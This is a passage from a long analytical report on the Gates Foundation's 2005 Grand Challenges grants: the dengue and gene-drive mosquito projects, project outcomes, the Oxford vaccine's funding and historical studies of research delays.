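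The trial was good, but it covered only one city. A systematic review, *Wolbachia‐carrying Aedes mosquitoes for preventing dengue infection*, looked for completed randomised trials up to January 2024 and found only that one. Results elsewhere might differ with the climate, the amount of dengue, existing mosquito control and residents' attitudes.

A second trial has since answered part of that objection. It ran from 2020 to 2024 in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, a dense city that had its largest dengue outbreak on record during the study. The researchers released the mosquitoes in randomly chosen neighbourhoods, while the rest kept standard measures such as insecticides. More than 5,700 children took part, according to the Straits Times' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off* (2026). They had regular blood tests whether or not they felt ill, so the trial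 also picked up infections without symptoms, which the Yogyakarta trial did not focus on.

*Results From Brazilian Trial Build Strong Case for Widespread Deployment* (Davis, 2026) reports that 4 percent of tests were positive in the treated areas and 14 percent in the untreated areas. The method was 68.5 percent effective against dengue and 73.3 percent effective against chikungunya, which the same mosquito carries. Its effectiveness was somewhat lower than in Yogyakarta, but the two trials measured different things, and their agreement is more important than the difference between their results.

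The researchers presented these results in November 2026. Albert Ko, one of the trial's leaders, thinks they could lead to WHO prequalification, a quality check that many aid agencies rely on when they buy health products. He also warned that the method reduces dengue without eliminating it. His colleague Maurício Nogueira expects the virus to develop resistance eventually, although he thinks the way *Wolbachia* works could make that harder.

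#### Approval and adoption

WHO has still not recommended the method, although the advisory group told it in 2020 to start preparing guidelines. In June 2026, WHO (2026) announced a new systematic review and said that its guideline group would meet in early 2027. It expected to publish any recommendations late that year, followed by an operating manual. On that schedule, an official recommendation would come about seven years after the advisory group's finding, which is longer than the whole first grant lasted. WHO gave no reason for the wait, but a plausible one is that it had only one completed trial to judge by.

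Some countries have not waited. Infobae's *Guatemala libera mosquitos con la bacteria Wolbachia para frenar el dengue* (2026) reports that in October 2026 PAHO's members added *Wolbachia* to the technologies they recommend against dengue in the Americas. About six million people in Brazil live in areas that the method protects, more than in any other country, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Mosquito 'antidengue', um avanço, mas não uma solução milagrosa no Brasil*. Dengue cases fell by 89 percent in Niterói, near Rio de Janeiro, and by 63 percent in Campo Grande. *Long-term durability and public health impact of city-wide wMel Wolbachia mosquito releases* reports that the protection in Niterói has lasted, but this is the account of the World Mosquito Program, which grew out of O'Neill's project.

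Six million people is still under 3 percent of Brazil's population. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Moustiques anti-dengue* reports that a factory opened in the southern city of Curitiba in 2025. It can produce 100 million eggs a week but had to cut output because the health ministry wasn't ordering enough, so production isn't what limits the method. In Rio, health teams used larvicides heavily, which harmed the released mosquitoes, and violence from organised crime kept workers out of some neighbourhoods. Brazil plans to start in 54 more municipalities in 2026, which would bring the total to 70.

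Every new place also needs its own preparation, though this costs less than the original research. Guatemala spent about two years on technical, regulatory and community work before its first releases in 2026, and crossed *Wolbachia* carriers with local mosquitoes so that the offspring would suit local conditions. In Laos, organisers trained 336 village health volunteers before releases began. The review *New solutions against the dengue global threat* concludes that covering every area with dengue isn't feasible, and that programmes should concentrate on densely populated places with many cases.

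Singapore also uses *Wolbachia* on a large scale, but it releases only infected males. Wild females that mate with them lay eggs that don't hatch, so the mosquito population shrinks. *Project Wolbachia now covers more than half of all households in Singapore* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the project covered 53 percent of households by October 2026. Males don't pass the bacterium on, so it cannot establish itself as it does in Brazil, and Singapore has to keep breeding and releasing mosquitoes. Singapore is rich enough to afford this, and Ko said that it planned to spend $500 million, but added that "the world is not Singapore".

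### A gene that spreads itself

The malaria project began with a calculation about inheritance. Austin Burt, an evolutionary biologist at Imperial College London, studied "selfish" genes, which spread through a population even when they don't benefit the animals that carry them. An animal normally has two copies of each chromosome and passes one to each offspring, so a gene on only one copy reaches about half of the offspring. A *homing gene* makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome at a particular place, and when the cell repairs the cut, it can copy the homing gene into the gap. Both chromosomes then carry the gene, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

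Suppose that copying always works, that the gene does its carriers no harm, and that it is on a share *q* of the chromosomes. A mosquito fails to pass the gene on only if it inherited no copy from either parent, and the chance of that is (1 − *q*)². The share of chromosomes without the gene is therefore squared each generation. If the gene starts on 1 percent of chromosomes, it is on about 72 percent after seven generations and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at around 1 percent.

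Burt wanted to use genes that harm their carriers, although such genes spread more slowly. If a homing gene broke a gene that female mosquitoes need to reproduce, the population would shrink as the damage spread. He also thought of making most offspring male, since only females bite. In 2003, working on a small Wellcome Trust grant, he predicted that a few modified mosquitoes could dominate a local population within 20 generations, or about two years. This approach is now called *gene drive*.

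#### From theory to the cage

The two-year estimate covered only what would happen after a release. In 2005 Burt's team received $8.8 million for five years. It first needed homing enzymes that would cut mosquito genes, because the known ones cut DNA sequences in yeast and other simple organisms. Grand Challenges' *Homing Endonuclease Genes* (2016) describes how a science journalist writing about Burt's theory found David Baker, a protein engineer in Seattle. Baker told the journalist that his laboratory could design new enzymes within six months, and he joined the team.

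The team expected a quick answer from fruit flies, which geneticists know well, and tested mosquitoes in parallel. The flies turned out to be a poor choice. Burt said later that if the team had tested only flies, he might have been disappointed enough to give up. The bigger grant had paid for the mosquito work, which rescued the project.

In 2008 the mosquito team made males whose sperm carried almost only the male chromosome, as intended. But the enzyme they used stayed active after fertilisation and killed the embryos, so the males were effectively sterile. The team did not produce a shorter-lived version of the enzyme until 2014. They then released modified males into five cages, at three times the number of wild mosquitoes, and in four cages the population died out within six generations.

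That was a proof of concept for skewing the sexes, but not yet a gene drive, because the modification could not sustain itself in the population. In a separate experiment in 2011, the team had shown that a homing gene could spread through caged mosquitoes. The target was a gene for green fluorescence, and after 12 generations more than half of the offspring no longer fluoresced.

Researchers at Imperial did not have a self-spreading gene that could wipe out a population until 2018, fifteen years after Burt's paper and thirteen after the first grant. That year they used CRISPR, a newer and more adaptable tool for cutting DNA, to target a gene that determines sex, and eliminated a caged population of *Anopheles gambiae*, Africa's main malaria mosquito. According to the World Economic Forum's *These scientists wiped out a mosquito population by hacking their DNA* (2018), using the gene would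 risk permanently changing the ecosystem. By then the foundation had extended the original grant with $4 million in 2010 and $19 million in 2012. Most of the delay happened because the enzymes were hard to make and living mosquitoes didn't behave as the theory had assumed, with political opposition playing little part.

#### Outside the laboratory

The team, now called Target Malaria, began setting up field sites in Mali, Burkina Faso and Uganda in 2011, years before it had a mosquito suitable for release. By 2015 African researchers were studying how wild males mate, because earlier work had concentrated on the females, which bite. Starting this early made sense because the releases would need local expertise and trust.

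Consent is harder to obtain for a gene drive than for *Wolbachia*. O'Neill could ask the owners of the gardens where he released mosquitoes for permission. Burt's mosquitoes are meant to spread well beyond the place of release, and the change could be permanent, so governments have to decide, possibly several at once. *Wolbachia* mosquitoes also aren't genetically modified and don't threaten to remove a species.

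In October 2023 Tesfagiorgis (2023), the head of Grand Challenges at the foundation, wrote in *Grand Challenges 2023* that the gene drive project had been going for 18 years and had worked in cages in Italy and Britain, but that nobody had tested it in the field. She thought success now depended on answering communities' and regulators' questions to their satisfaction. WHO's advisory group was still advising gene drive developers at its October 2024 meeting (WHO, 2025).

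The project then lost one of its main countries. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria to stop work immediately and destroy its remaining mosquito samples, according to lionessofjudah, in *Bill Gates-Funded Project in Colombia Releases 30 Million Bacteria-Infected Mosquitoes Per Week*. This Substack newsletter is openly hostile to Gates, so its account of the government's motives (biosafety, low impact and scientific sovereignty) needs some caution. But it lists other reports of the closure from the same week, including one in Alliance Magazine, which covers philanthropy, so the halt itself is probably not in doubt.

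The order did not apply to Mali or Uganda, and other teams are working on similar mosquitoes. According to the same newsletter, in 2023 the foundation put $15 million into Transmission Zero, a project led by Imperial and Tanzania's Ifakara Health Institute. The project aimed to begin field trials by 2027. Even if it meets that date, the first trials will come 22 years after the first grant.

Science, including work on a badly timed enzyme, took up most of the gene drive project's time before 2018. Burkina Faso's government ordered the halt twenty years into the project, so the order can't explain the whole delay. Politics may well determine whether anyone ever uses a gene drive, and how soon.

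### A laboratory in the hand

The fourth project has the least public documentation. Paul Yager, a bioengineer at the University of Washington, won a grant in 2005 to build a blood-testing device for remote clinics. A health worker would put a small sample of blood on a disposable card, the size of a credit card and preloaded with the necessary chemicals. The worker would then insert the card into a reader about the size of a hand-held computer and get results in about ten minutes. Yager's team meant to test for bacterial infections, poor nutrition and illnesses related to HIV.

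By 2010 the goal had shifted. That December, the Deccan Herald described a plan to split a single drop of blood into a dozen parts and test for flu, malaria, typhoid, dengue, measles and several other infections within 30 minutes. This was more useful in one way, because these diseases can all start with a fever and a nurse may not be able to tell them apart. It was also hard to build, because each test needs its own chemistry, all the tests have to work on the same card, and each gets only about a twelfth of a drop of blood.

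The foundation did not renew the grant. The newspaper gave no reason for this, and reported no finished device.

The foundation did keep the idea of such a machine, but the doubts Gates raised in 2014 about other teams' prototypes also apply to Yager's device. A test for twelve infections is most useful in a clinic that stocks drugs for all of them, and the remote clinics Gates had in mind often don't. Even a perfect device in 2010 would have depended on the supply of medicines for its usefulness, much as the benefit of a heat-stable vaccine depended on what else had to be refrigerated.

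This is an inference from what happened later and doesn't show why the foundation stopped paying Yager. The technical difficulty of his design may have been reason enough.

### The causes compared

Translation, Gates's preferred explanation, fits the dengue project best. Its science was largely finished within about eight years, and the trials and the wait for WHO have taken longer than that. In the other three projects, the team either had trouble with the science or produced something of little use to clinics by itself. The dates in the table run from the first grants in 2005, although O'Neill and Burt had both begun earlier.

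| Project | Science | Trials | Approval and consent | Manufacture and adoption | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-stable vaccines | 2005–2010; several methods worked in the laboratory | Sievers was preparing tests in India in 2010 | Not reached for the new methods by 2010 | Not reached by 2010 | Dependence on an existing system: clinics still needed refrigerators for other vaccines |
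| *Wolbachia* against dengue | 2005–2013, including the choice of strain in the field | Yogyakarta, reviewed by WHO's advisers in 2020; Belo Horizonte, 2020–2024, reported in 2026 | Australian permission and consent, about 2009–2011; WHO recommendation possible in late 2027 | Releases since 2011; six million people covered in Brazil by 2026 | Translation, after a scientific surprise changed the method |
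| Gene drive against malaria | 2005–2018, up to the elimination of a caged population | No field test by October 2023; another team aims for 2027 | Work stopped in Burkina Faso in August 2025 | Not reached | Scientific surprise until 2018, then consent and politics |
| Hand-held diagnostic device | 2005–2010; grant not renewed | None reported by 2010 | Not reached by 2010 | Not reached by 2010 | Uncertain; probably technical difficulty and dependence on an existing system, the supply of treatment |

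## What have the 44 grants produced after twenty years?

The foundation wanted its grants to produce health tools for poor countries. By that standard, one of the 44 projects, the dengue work, has clearly succeeded. A handful of others gave scientists methods or knowledge that they still use. Most of the rest have ended or have taken twenty years to reach early trials. The largest benefit that can be linked to the programme is the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, which came from a laboratory that the foundation had paid to work on malaria, though the foundation's contribution to the vaccine was small.

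### The foundation's own count

The Gates Foundation's *Awards* page lists 43 grants dated July 2005 and one, probably the 44th project, dated August 2006, for rapid diagnostic tests at Northwestern University. In 2014 Buchsbaum sorted all 44 by outcome. Nine (20 percent) were on a path towards development, meaning their proof of concept was strong enough for the foundation to fund the next stage, with partners where possible. Ten more were supplying essential tools or knowledge to other development projects. The remaining 25 (57 percent) were doing neither, though many had made solid scientific progress.

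Buchsbaum put the dengue project among the nine. Douglas Young's work on latent tuberculosis was among the ten. It never produced the promised new drugs, but it led scientists to see tuberculosis as a wide spectrum rather than as either active or latent. The 25 ranged from a company that failed financially to a project by the Nobel laureate Ralph Steinman, whose discoveries about immune cells nobody had yet turned into a product.

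The three groups describe how far the research had got, and none is for products in use. Buchsbaum thought entry to the development pipeline was a "reasonably independent" test, because the foundation aims to pick the best candidates regardless of who paid for the early work. But the people choosing worked for the foundation, and presumably knew its own projects better than projects funded by others.

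In *How Do We Measure The Impact of Grand Challenges*, Buchsbaum (2015) wrote that 38 percent of the first projects were either in line to lead to a product or had produced insights key to one, down from a total of 43 percent in his 2014 figures. The difference is only about two projects, and he may have defined the categories differently, but he didn't explain it. The foundation does not appear to have published a newer count.

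### Where the projects stand

The table covers 17 of the projects, which received about 44 percent of the money in the first round of offers. The last column gives the latest clear development and its date. An old date probably means the work has stopped, although a small project can continue for years without attracting notice.

| Group | Project, leader and 2005 grant | Aim in 2005 | Latest known status |
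|---|---|---|---|
| In use | *Wolbachia* against dengue (O'Neill, $6.7 million) | Mosquitoes that die before they can pass on dengue | Protects about six million people in Brazil (2026) |
| | Population health measurement (Murray, $18.8 million) | Estimates of causes of death from incomplete records | Researchers use its interview method in countries with poor death records (2025) |
| Still in trials or development | Weakened malaria parasite (Kappe, $13.5 million) | A malaria vaccine | Protected about half of a small group of volunteers (2022) |
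| | Gene drive (Burt, $8.8 million) | Genes that spread through malaria mosquitoes | No field release; Burkina Faso stopped the work there (2025) |
| | Engineered immunity (Baltimore, $13.9 million) | Reprogrammed immune cells against HIV | Team dropped the original method by 2010; a related one reached a small safety trial (2022) |
| | Banana (Dale, $1.1 million) | More vitamins A and E and iron | Field trials; no release to farmers (2025) |
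| | Cassava (Sayre, $7.5 million) | More protein, vitamins, iron and zinc | Field trials; no release to farmers (2025) |
| | Sorghum (Africa Harvest, $16.9 million) | More digestible grain with more nutrients | Field trials; no release to farmers (2025) |
| Ended or blocked | Tuberculosis vaccine (Andersen, $11.3 million) | A vaccine for people already infected | Failed to stop tuberculosis returning in a trial of treated patients (2025) |
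| | Rice (Beyer, $11.3 million) | Golden Rice with added vitamin E, iron and zinc | A Philippine court blocked ordinary Golden Rice (2024); no release of the enriched version |
| | Vaccines in bacterial spores (Sonenshein, $5 million) | Vaccines that need no refrigeration | Grant ended before human trials (2010) |
| | Hand-held diagnostic device (Yager, $15.4 million) | Several blood tests on one card | Grant not renewed, as technical obstacles and rival devices appeared (2010) |
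| | Mosquito repellents (Axel and Vosshall, $5 million) | Chemicals that block a mosquito's sense of smell | Five promising compounds (2010); no known product |
| Useful for something else | Viral-vector vaccines (Hill, $10 million) | Better vaccines for malaria, HIV and tuberculosis | No licensed vaccine of this type for the three diseases; some of the expertise fed into a COVID-19 vaccine (2020) |
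| | Exhausted immune cells (Ahmed, $12.5 million) | A better and cheaper treatment for hepatitis C | Same biology underlies cancer drugs on sale since 2014 |
| | Malaria genome network (Kwiatkowski, $16.4 million) | Clues to natural immunity, to guide vaccines | Network shares genetic data that help to track drug resistance (2025) |
| | Latent tuberculosis (Young, $20 million) | Drugs that cure hidden infection | No drug from the project; changed the scientific picture of the disease (2014) |

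A product in use leaves more public traces than a discontinued line of research, so the other 27 projects probably did worse on average. The proportions in the table therefore probably overstate the success rate of the whole portfolio.

### Tools for researchers

Christopher Murray's team reached its users fairly quickly. In many poor countries people die at home and no doctor records the cause. The team developed a form of *verbal autopsy*, in which an interviewer asks the family about the symptoms before death and a computer compares the answers with those for deaths whose cause a hospital had confirmed. Other groups were already using verbal autopsies, and the project contributed a better way of checking and interpreting them. The method doesn't need a factory or a drug regulator, so it avoided most of the steps that held up the dengue project. Its effect on health is indirect, because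 it depends on whether governments use the information to spend their money better.

Dominic Kwiatkowski's project linked malaria research groups in 20 countries, 14 of which had malaria. They compared the genes of people who survived the disease with those of people who died. The aim was to understand natural resistance well enough to guide vaccine design, but no vaccine in use has come from it. The network outlived the grant and also studies the genes of the parasite and the mosquito. Health officials can use the parasite data to see where malaria is becoming resistant to drugs, a use that Kwiatkowski's 2005 project summary didn't mention.

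### Vaccines and engineered antibodies

Stefan Kappe's vaccine consists of live malaria parasites from which his team deleted the genes needed to leave the liver. The parasites reach the liver, trigger an immune response and die there. In the trial published in 2022, volunteers received them through the bites of about 200 infected mosquitoes per session, which was acceptable for a proof of concept but impossible as a public health programme. A usable vaccine would have to be injectable and protect more than half of those who receive it.

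Peter Andersen's tuberculosis vaccine got further in trials but failed. Researchers in South Africa and Tanzania gave it to people who had just finished treatment, to see if it would keep the disease from coming back. If anything, tuberculosis returned more often in the vaccinated group. The trial did not directly test the grant's stated goal of protecting people with latent infections, but the result makes success there look less likely.

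David Baltimore proposed the most radical project, which was to take stem cells from a patient and reprogram them with a virus so that the white blood cells they grew into would make antibodies against HIV. According to a December 2010 New York Times report, reprinted in the Morung Express, a foundation document concluded that the approach "proved too difficult". The virus carried a cancer risk, and a foundation official admitted that harvesting bone marrow from rural Africans "wasn't really practical", a problem that was foreseeable in 2005. The foundation let the team switch to injecting antibody genes into muscle. In 2022, American government researchers reported that a treatment of this kind had made a few volunteers with HIV produce such an antibody, though it is still far from being a medicine.

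### The crops

No farmer appears to grow any of the enriched varieties commercially. All four projects depended on genetic modification. A team must first get several nutrients into one plant without reducing its yield, and then find a government willing to approve the result. In 2010 the cassava team thought it would need until about 2020.

Golden Rice, the starting point for Peter Beyer's project, shows how the timetable slipped. In June 2005 Grand Challenges in Global Health wrote that the original version, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A, was "already being introduced in Asia". Sixteen years later, in 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court cancelled the permit after opponents argued that its safety was unsettled. Beyer's team wanted to add vitamin E, iron and zinc, and that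 version would presumably need its own approval.

### Exhausted immune cells

Unlike the crops, Rafi Ahmed's project produced a result that too many people wanted. In a long infection, the T cells that should kill infected cells gradually stop working. Ahmed's group found that these T cells grow surface receptors that act as brakes, and that blocking one of these receptors, PD-1, could revive the cells. His team hoped to use this against hepatitis C. By 2010 the NIH and the drug companies Genentech and Bristol-Myers Squibb were offering him money because T cells also fight cancer. Drugs that block PD-1 have been on sale since 2014 and are now among the most important cancer medicines.

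The grant does not deserve credit for the cancer drugs that target PD-1. Tasuku Honjo's laboratory in Japan had discovered PD-1 in the early 1990s, and Ahmed's group published its central finding in mice within about six months of the award, so most of that work must have come first. Hepatitis C, the disease named in the grant application, became curable from about 2013 through antiviral pills that have nothing to do with exhausted T cells. The cancer drugs are so expensive that few patients in poor countries get them.

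### The COVID-19 vaccine

There is a stronger case that Adrian Hill's project produced an unplanned benefit for poor countries. Hill, a geneticist at Oxford, had been trying to make a malaria vaccine since the late 1980s. Most vaccines work mainly through antibodies, which attack germs in the blood. Hill also wanted to provoke T cells, because they can destroy infected liver cells before the malaria parasite gets out. He tried to do this with a *viral vector*, a harmless virus that carries a gene from the germ into the body's cells. The cells make the germ's protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

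In 2003 Hill tested an early version on almost 300 volunteers in The Gambia. Nearly all of them produced T cells, but after 11 weeks they were as likely to have caught malaria as unvaccinated people. The Gates Foundation's *Enhancing the Immunogenicity and Efficacy of Vectored Vaccines* (2016) reports that Hill used the $10 million to hire researchers, who found more than 70 candidate adjuvants, which are additives that strengthen an immune response. It adds that two years in, the grant's manager was disappointed with his progress.

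The breakthrough came from outside in 2006, when Riccardo Cortese, who ran a small company called Okairos, brought evidence to Oxford that a common cold virus from chimpanzees made a good vector. Human cold viruses were a poor choice for Africa, because people there had been exposed to them so often that their immune systems would attack the vaccine. Hill and Okairos combined the chimpanzee virus with Hill's older vector, and the number of T cells rose from about 400 to more than 2,000 per millilitre of blood. The new vaccine fully protected only 3 of 14 volunteers in Oxford, but it cut the risk of infection by 67 percent among 121 Kenyan men.

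The malaria vaccine candidate from this grant never became a product, and a later trial in young children in Burkina Faso found no clear protection. In 2023 WHO recommended R21, another malaria vaccine from Hill's institute, but R21 consists of protein particles and works mainly through antibodies, so it didn't come out of the search the grant paid for.

#### From malaria to COVID-19

Okairos controlled its chimpanzee virus, and in 2013 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline bought Okairos for $325 million. Hill's colleagues wanted a vector they could use against any disease without an industrial partner. According to the Jenner Institute, the Oxford centre that Hill led, the team started from another chimpanzee virus, supplied by a Swedish scientist. A graduate student, Matthew Dicks, removed the genes the virus needs to multiply in human cells and swapped in a gene from a human virus to make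 the vector easier to manufacture. This vector, ChAdOx1, was later used in the COVID-19 vaccine.

Sarah Gilbert's group then used ChAdOx1 in a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, with support from the UK Vaccines Network. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* reports that the MERS vaccine had already been through early human trials when COVID-19 appeared, so the team knew that the vector was safe and could provoke an immune response. In March 2020 British public funders added £2.6 million for laboratory work, the first trial and manufacturing of a COVID-19 vaccine. Regulators approved it that December, and the analytics firm Airfinity later estimated it had saved about six million lives in its first year of use. AstraZeneca stopped selling it in 2024, when newer vaccines had replaced it.

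The Gates Foundation's money therefore helped to pay for a laboratory that was learning to use viral vectors, but the records do not show that it paid for ChAdOx1. In its published history, the Jenner Institute thanks the Wellcome Trust for its vector laboratory and doesn't mention the Gates Foundation. Even in the malaria work, the grant covered only laboratory research, while the Medical Research Council, the European Commission, the Wellcome Trust and others paid for the trials. According to the foundation, the grant supported the vaccine "in a large part" and built on about $20 million from others. By those figures, the grant provided about a third of the money.

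#### How much of the money?

Oxford has disclosed its funding for chimpanzee-virus vaccines in reply to freedom of information requests. Between January 2004 and October 2020 it received at least £104.2 million, of which £69.3 million came before the pandemic. The table breaks down the £69.3 million.

| Source of funds before 2020 | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas governments, including the European Union | 26.3 | 37.9% |
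| Charities | 21.5 | 31.0% |
| Public-private partnerships | 12.9 | 18.7% |
| UK government | 5.5 | 8.0% |
| Industry | 2.0 | 2.8% |
| Others | 1.2 | 1.7% |

The largest single funders were the European Commission with 34 percent, the Wellcome Trust with 20.4 percent and CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, with 17.5 percent. Subtracting Wellcome's share from the charity total leaves about £7.3 million from all other charities. Hill's $10 million grant was worth about £7.2 million at the exchange rate of early 2021. If Oxford counted it as charity funding, the grant could have made up at most about a tenth of the money before the pandemic and 7 percent of the total. Most of the grant went on adjuvants for malaria, so the part that helped ChAdOx1 was probably much smaller.

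These figures cover only grants to Hill and Gilbert before 2020, and they leave out about £18 million in grants whose titles were too vague to classify. Adding that sum would slightly lower the possible share of Hill's grant. The funding statements in 100 scientific papers on the technology are consistent with these figures. The four most frequently named funders are the Wellcome Trust (107 times), the Jenner Institute (73), the Medical Research Council (66) and the NIH (64), and the Gates Foundation is not among them. During 2020 the British government supplied 95.5 percent of the money.

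The Gates Foundation may have done more for the vaccine by helping to set up CEPI in 2017, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. CEPI then paid for work on ChAdOx1 vaccines. That programme was separate from Grand Challenges, and its purpose was much closer to what happened in 2020.

A grant's share of the money is also only a rough guide to its share of the credit. If Hill would have found another funder in 2005, his grant made no difference to COVID-19. But if it kept his researchers together in the years when their vaccine wasn't working, it may deserve far more than a tenth of the credit. Hill valued the grant because it let him start again when there was, he said, "a huge risk this would yield absolutely nothing". But he already had several other funders, so it seems more likely that he would have found the money elsewhere.

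### Credit without a comparison

The same uncertainty applies to the whole programme, because we don't know what would have happened without the grants. The dengue project is the strongest example of a grant that changed events, if Scott O'Neill was right that nobody else would have paid for it. He is not neutral, but the plan was so odd that he may well be right. Ahmed's grant is at the other extreme, because companies were competing to pay him.

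Buchsbaum discussed the problem openly in 2015, using as an example a later programme that USAID, the American government's aid agency, ran with partners. Nepal had begun to clean newborn babies' umbilical cords with a cheap antiseptic, and HeraldNet reported that this had saved an estimated 5,000 lives. Researchers had already shown that the antiseptic worked and that Nepal's health service could deliver it. The grant paid to spread its use across the country, so it was reasonable to credit the programme with making that happen sooner, but Buchsbaum could not say by how many years.

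He was less careful about dengue, predicting that the dengue project alone would save enough money to pay for every Grand Challenges grant ever made. He wrote this five years before WHO's advisers reviewed the first randomised trial, and the prediction has yet to be checked. He also proposed crediting the programme with knowledge that hadn't yet led to a product and with research skills built up in poorer countries. Both are real benefits, but when a funder adds new kinds of success after the results are in, it is harder for anyone to conclude that it failed.

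The foundation could have compared the teams it funded with the best of those it rejected, by checking how many of the rejected teams got their ideas into trials with money from elsewhere. Its panels had judged more than 400 full proposals, and it turned down about nine in ten. The foundation did survey rejected applicants to its later programme of small grants. Buchsbaum reported that 43 percent of respondents had thought of their idea in response to the call, and that 8 percent had found money for it elsewhere. This suggests that most of those ideas would not have progressed without a grant, but the survey covers only people who chose to reply, and it is weak evidence about eminent scientists asking for $10 million.

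The foundation's retrospective can't fill the gap either, because it covers only 14 projects, which the foundation chose itself. It leaves out the hand-held diagnostic device, three of the four crops, and all three grants under the challenge to develop vaccines that need no refrigeration. It does include some disappointments, such as Young's and Baltimore's, but a reader who knew only those 14 projects would think much better of the programme than one who had seen the list of 44.

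### The evaluation that Varmus asked for

Nobody seems to have published an independent evaluation of the 2005 grants. Global Justice Now (2016), a campaign group and persistent critic of the foundation, complained that its programmes were "not subject to independent or public evaluation", whereas governments have to account for their aid. The apparent lack of a published evaluation of these grants supports that complaint.

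Other funders who copied the model did publish evaluations. Grand Challenges Canada, funded by the Canadian government, released the findings of an outside evaluation and of an international expert panel. Both were favourable, though the panel added that the full effect on health was still to come. USAID (2022) published a long evaluation of its own Grand Challenges, with case studies, survey results and an analysis of how it had awarded its contracts. Both programmes published evaluations because they spent public money and had to answer to a government, while the Gates Foundation answers mainly to its trustees.

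There is no evaluation, only the foundation's blog posts. In *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation*, Buchsbaum (2018) thought that the network of partner programmes might prove more valuable than the innovations. He named three successes, a device for difficult births and two companies that make data tools for vaccine supply. All came from later grants, and he named none of the original 44 projects, which were then thirteen years old.

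### Does the verdict of 2014 still stand?

HeraldNet's judgement that no project had yet done much to save lives was fair at the time. It no longer holds, because the dengue project, now backed by two randomised trials, protects millions of people. Gates's revised guess in 2010 of about ten more years was roughly right for that project.

Gates had hoped that 20 percent of the grants would be saving lives by 2019. By a strict count, the dengue project is the only one of the 44 doing so in 2026, or about 2 percent. Counting Murray's measurement tools, which save lives only indirectly, would make it two. Dengue makes many more people ill than it kills, so most of the benefit so far has been avoided illness and hospital stays. The deaths that Gates wanted to prevent in 2003 were mainly from AIDS, malaria and tuberculosis, and no vaccine or drug from the 44 projects is yet in general use against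 any of them.

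## Could the delay have been predicted?

The delay could have been predicted without inside knowledge. By 2003 economists had published figures on how long drugs spend in trials, and the American government had paid for two large studies that traced inventions back to the research behind them. None of this work suggested that five years would be enough. It was much harder to predict how many of the projects would succeed at all.

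### What anyone could have looked up in 2003

In 1991 the economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues estimated that a new drug in the United States took 8.2 years from its first tests in people to approval. In 2003 they revised this to 7.5 years. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of research on delays in medicine, lists both figures. At the faster rate, if one of the foundation's teams had begun testing a drug in people on the day its grant started, in mid-2005, the drug would have been approved around the end of 2012. Most of the 44 projects were far from human tests, and more steps follow approval.

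Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues had also measured how often promising early research leads to treatments. They published *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* on 15 April 2003, about two weeks before the board advertised for ideas. In six leading journals from 1979 to 1983, they found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, researchers had published randomised trials of only 27 of the 101 technologies, and 19 had at least one favourable result. Five were licensed, and doctors used only one of those widely.

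The record of those 101 promises would have predicted the results of the Grand Challenges much better than the foundation did. If 44 projects did equally well, about two would be licensed after twenty years, with roughly a one in three chance that any was in wide use. The programme has produced the dengue mosquitoes and, by a looser count, Christopher Murray's method for estimating causes of death. The match is partly luck, since the numbers are tiny and the foundation's teams had far more money and had passed a strict selection.

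The article also reported that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later. When one of the original authors worked in industry, clinical testing came about eight times faster, although the estimate is rough (the plausible range is 3 to 19). In *Materializing research promises*, a January 2004 commentary, Ioannidis inferred that companies mostly develop ideas they have been involved in from the start. He also suggested that basic scientists had promised too much because they had oversimplified the diseases. Both explanations should have worried a funder that was giving most of its money to academics, for diseases that companies had little reason to treat.

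### Weapons and video recorders

The closest thing to a study of directed research was *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the US military's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering. Teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems, identified science and technology that the previous generation of equipment had lacked, and traced each advance to its origin. They found 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

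Basic research aimed at an assigned problem reached weapons development about nine years after the initial idea, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Gates could fairly have cited this as an argument for directed research. But nine years is almost twice the five-year timetable, and the figure covers only ideas that ended up in a finished system. The Defense Department also paid for most of the research and bought the results, so nobody had to persuade a foreign health ministry to adopt them.

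The project also found that planners had been too optimistic. Work on the Bullpup missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Lance missile began after assurances that the necessary science and technology were already available, but they were not. About 41 percent of the events that contributed to the Lance happened after its development had started. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the project, explained that engineers judge a new system by extrapolating from their experience, and the more advanced the system, the further they have to extrapolate.

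The National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research, soon had its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five innovations, some as far back as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, the magnetic materials used in early computer memory, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. About 70 percent of the events it recorded were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, according to a comparison of the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). The history of the magnetic materials runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to their first commercial use in the early 1950s.

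Mission-oriented research came later than non-mission research. Ten years before an innovation, 85 percent of the non-mission events had happened but only 62 percent of the mission-oriented ones, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. So a funder who starts when the basic science is nearly complete might reasonably hope for a product in about ten years, while one who starts earlier may have to wait two or three decades.

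Each study reached a conclusion that suited its sponsor, and its method helped. The military teams looked back only about 20 years, so they were bound to miss the longest lags. The National Science Foundation's teams had wide discretion over what counted as non-mission research. The studies disagreed about who deserved credit for inventions, but neither supports a five-year timetable. The Grand Challenges board declined to fund exploratory research, in effect assuming that most of it was already done for all fourteen problems. That assumption was clearly wrong for gene drive and latent tuberculosis.

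### The seventeen-year average

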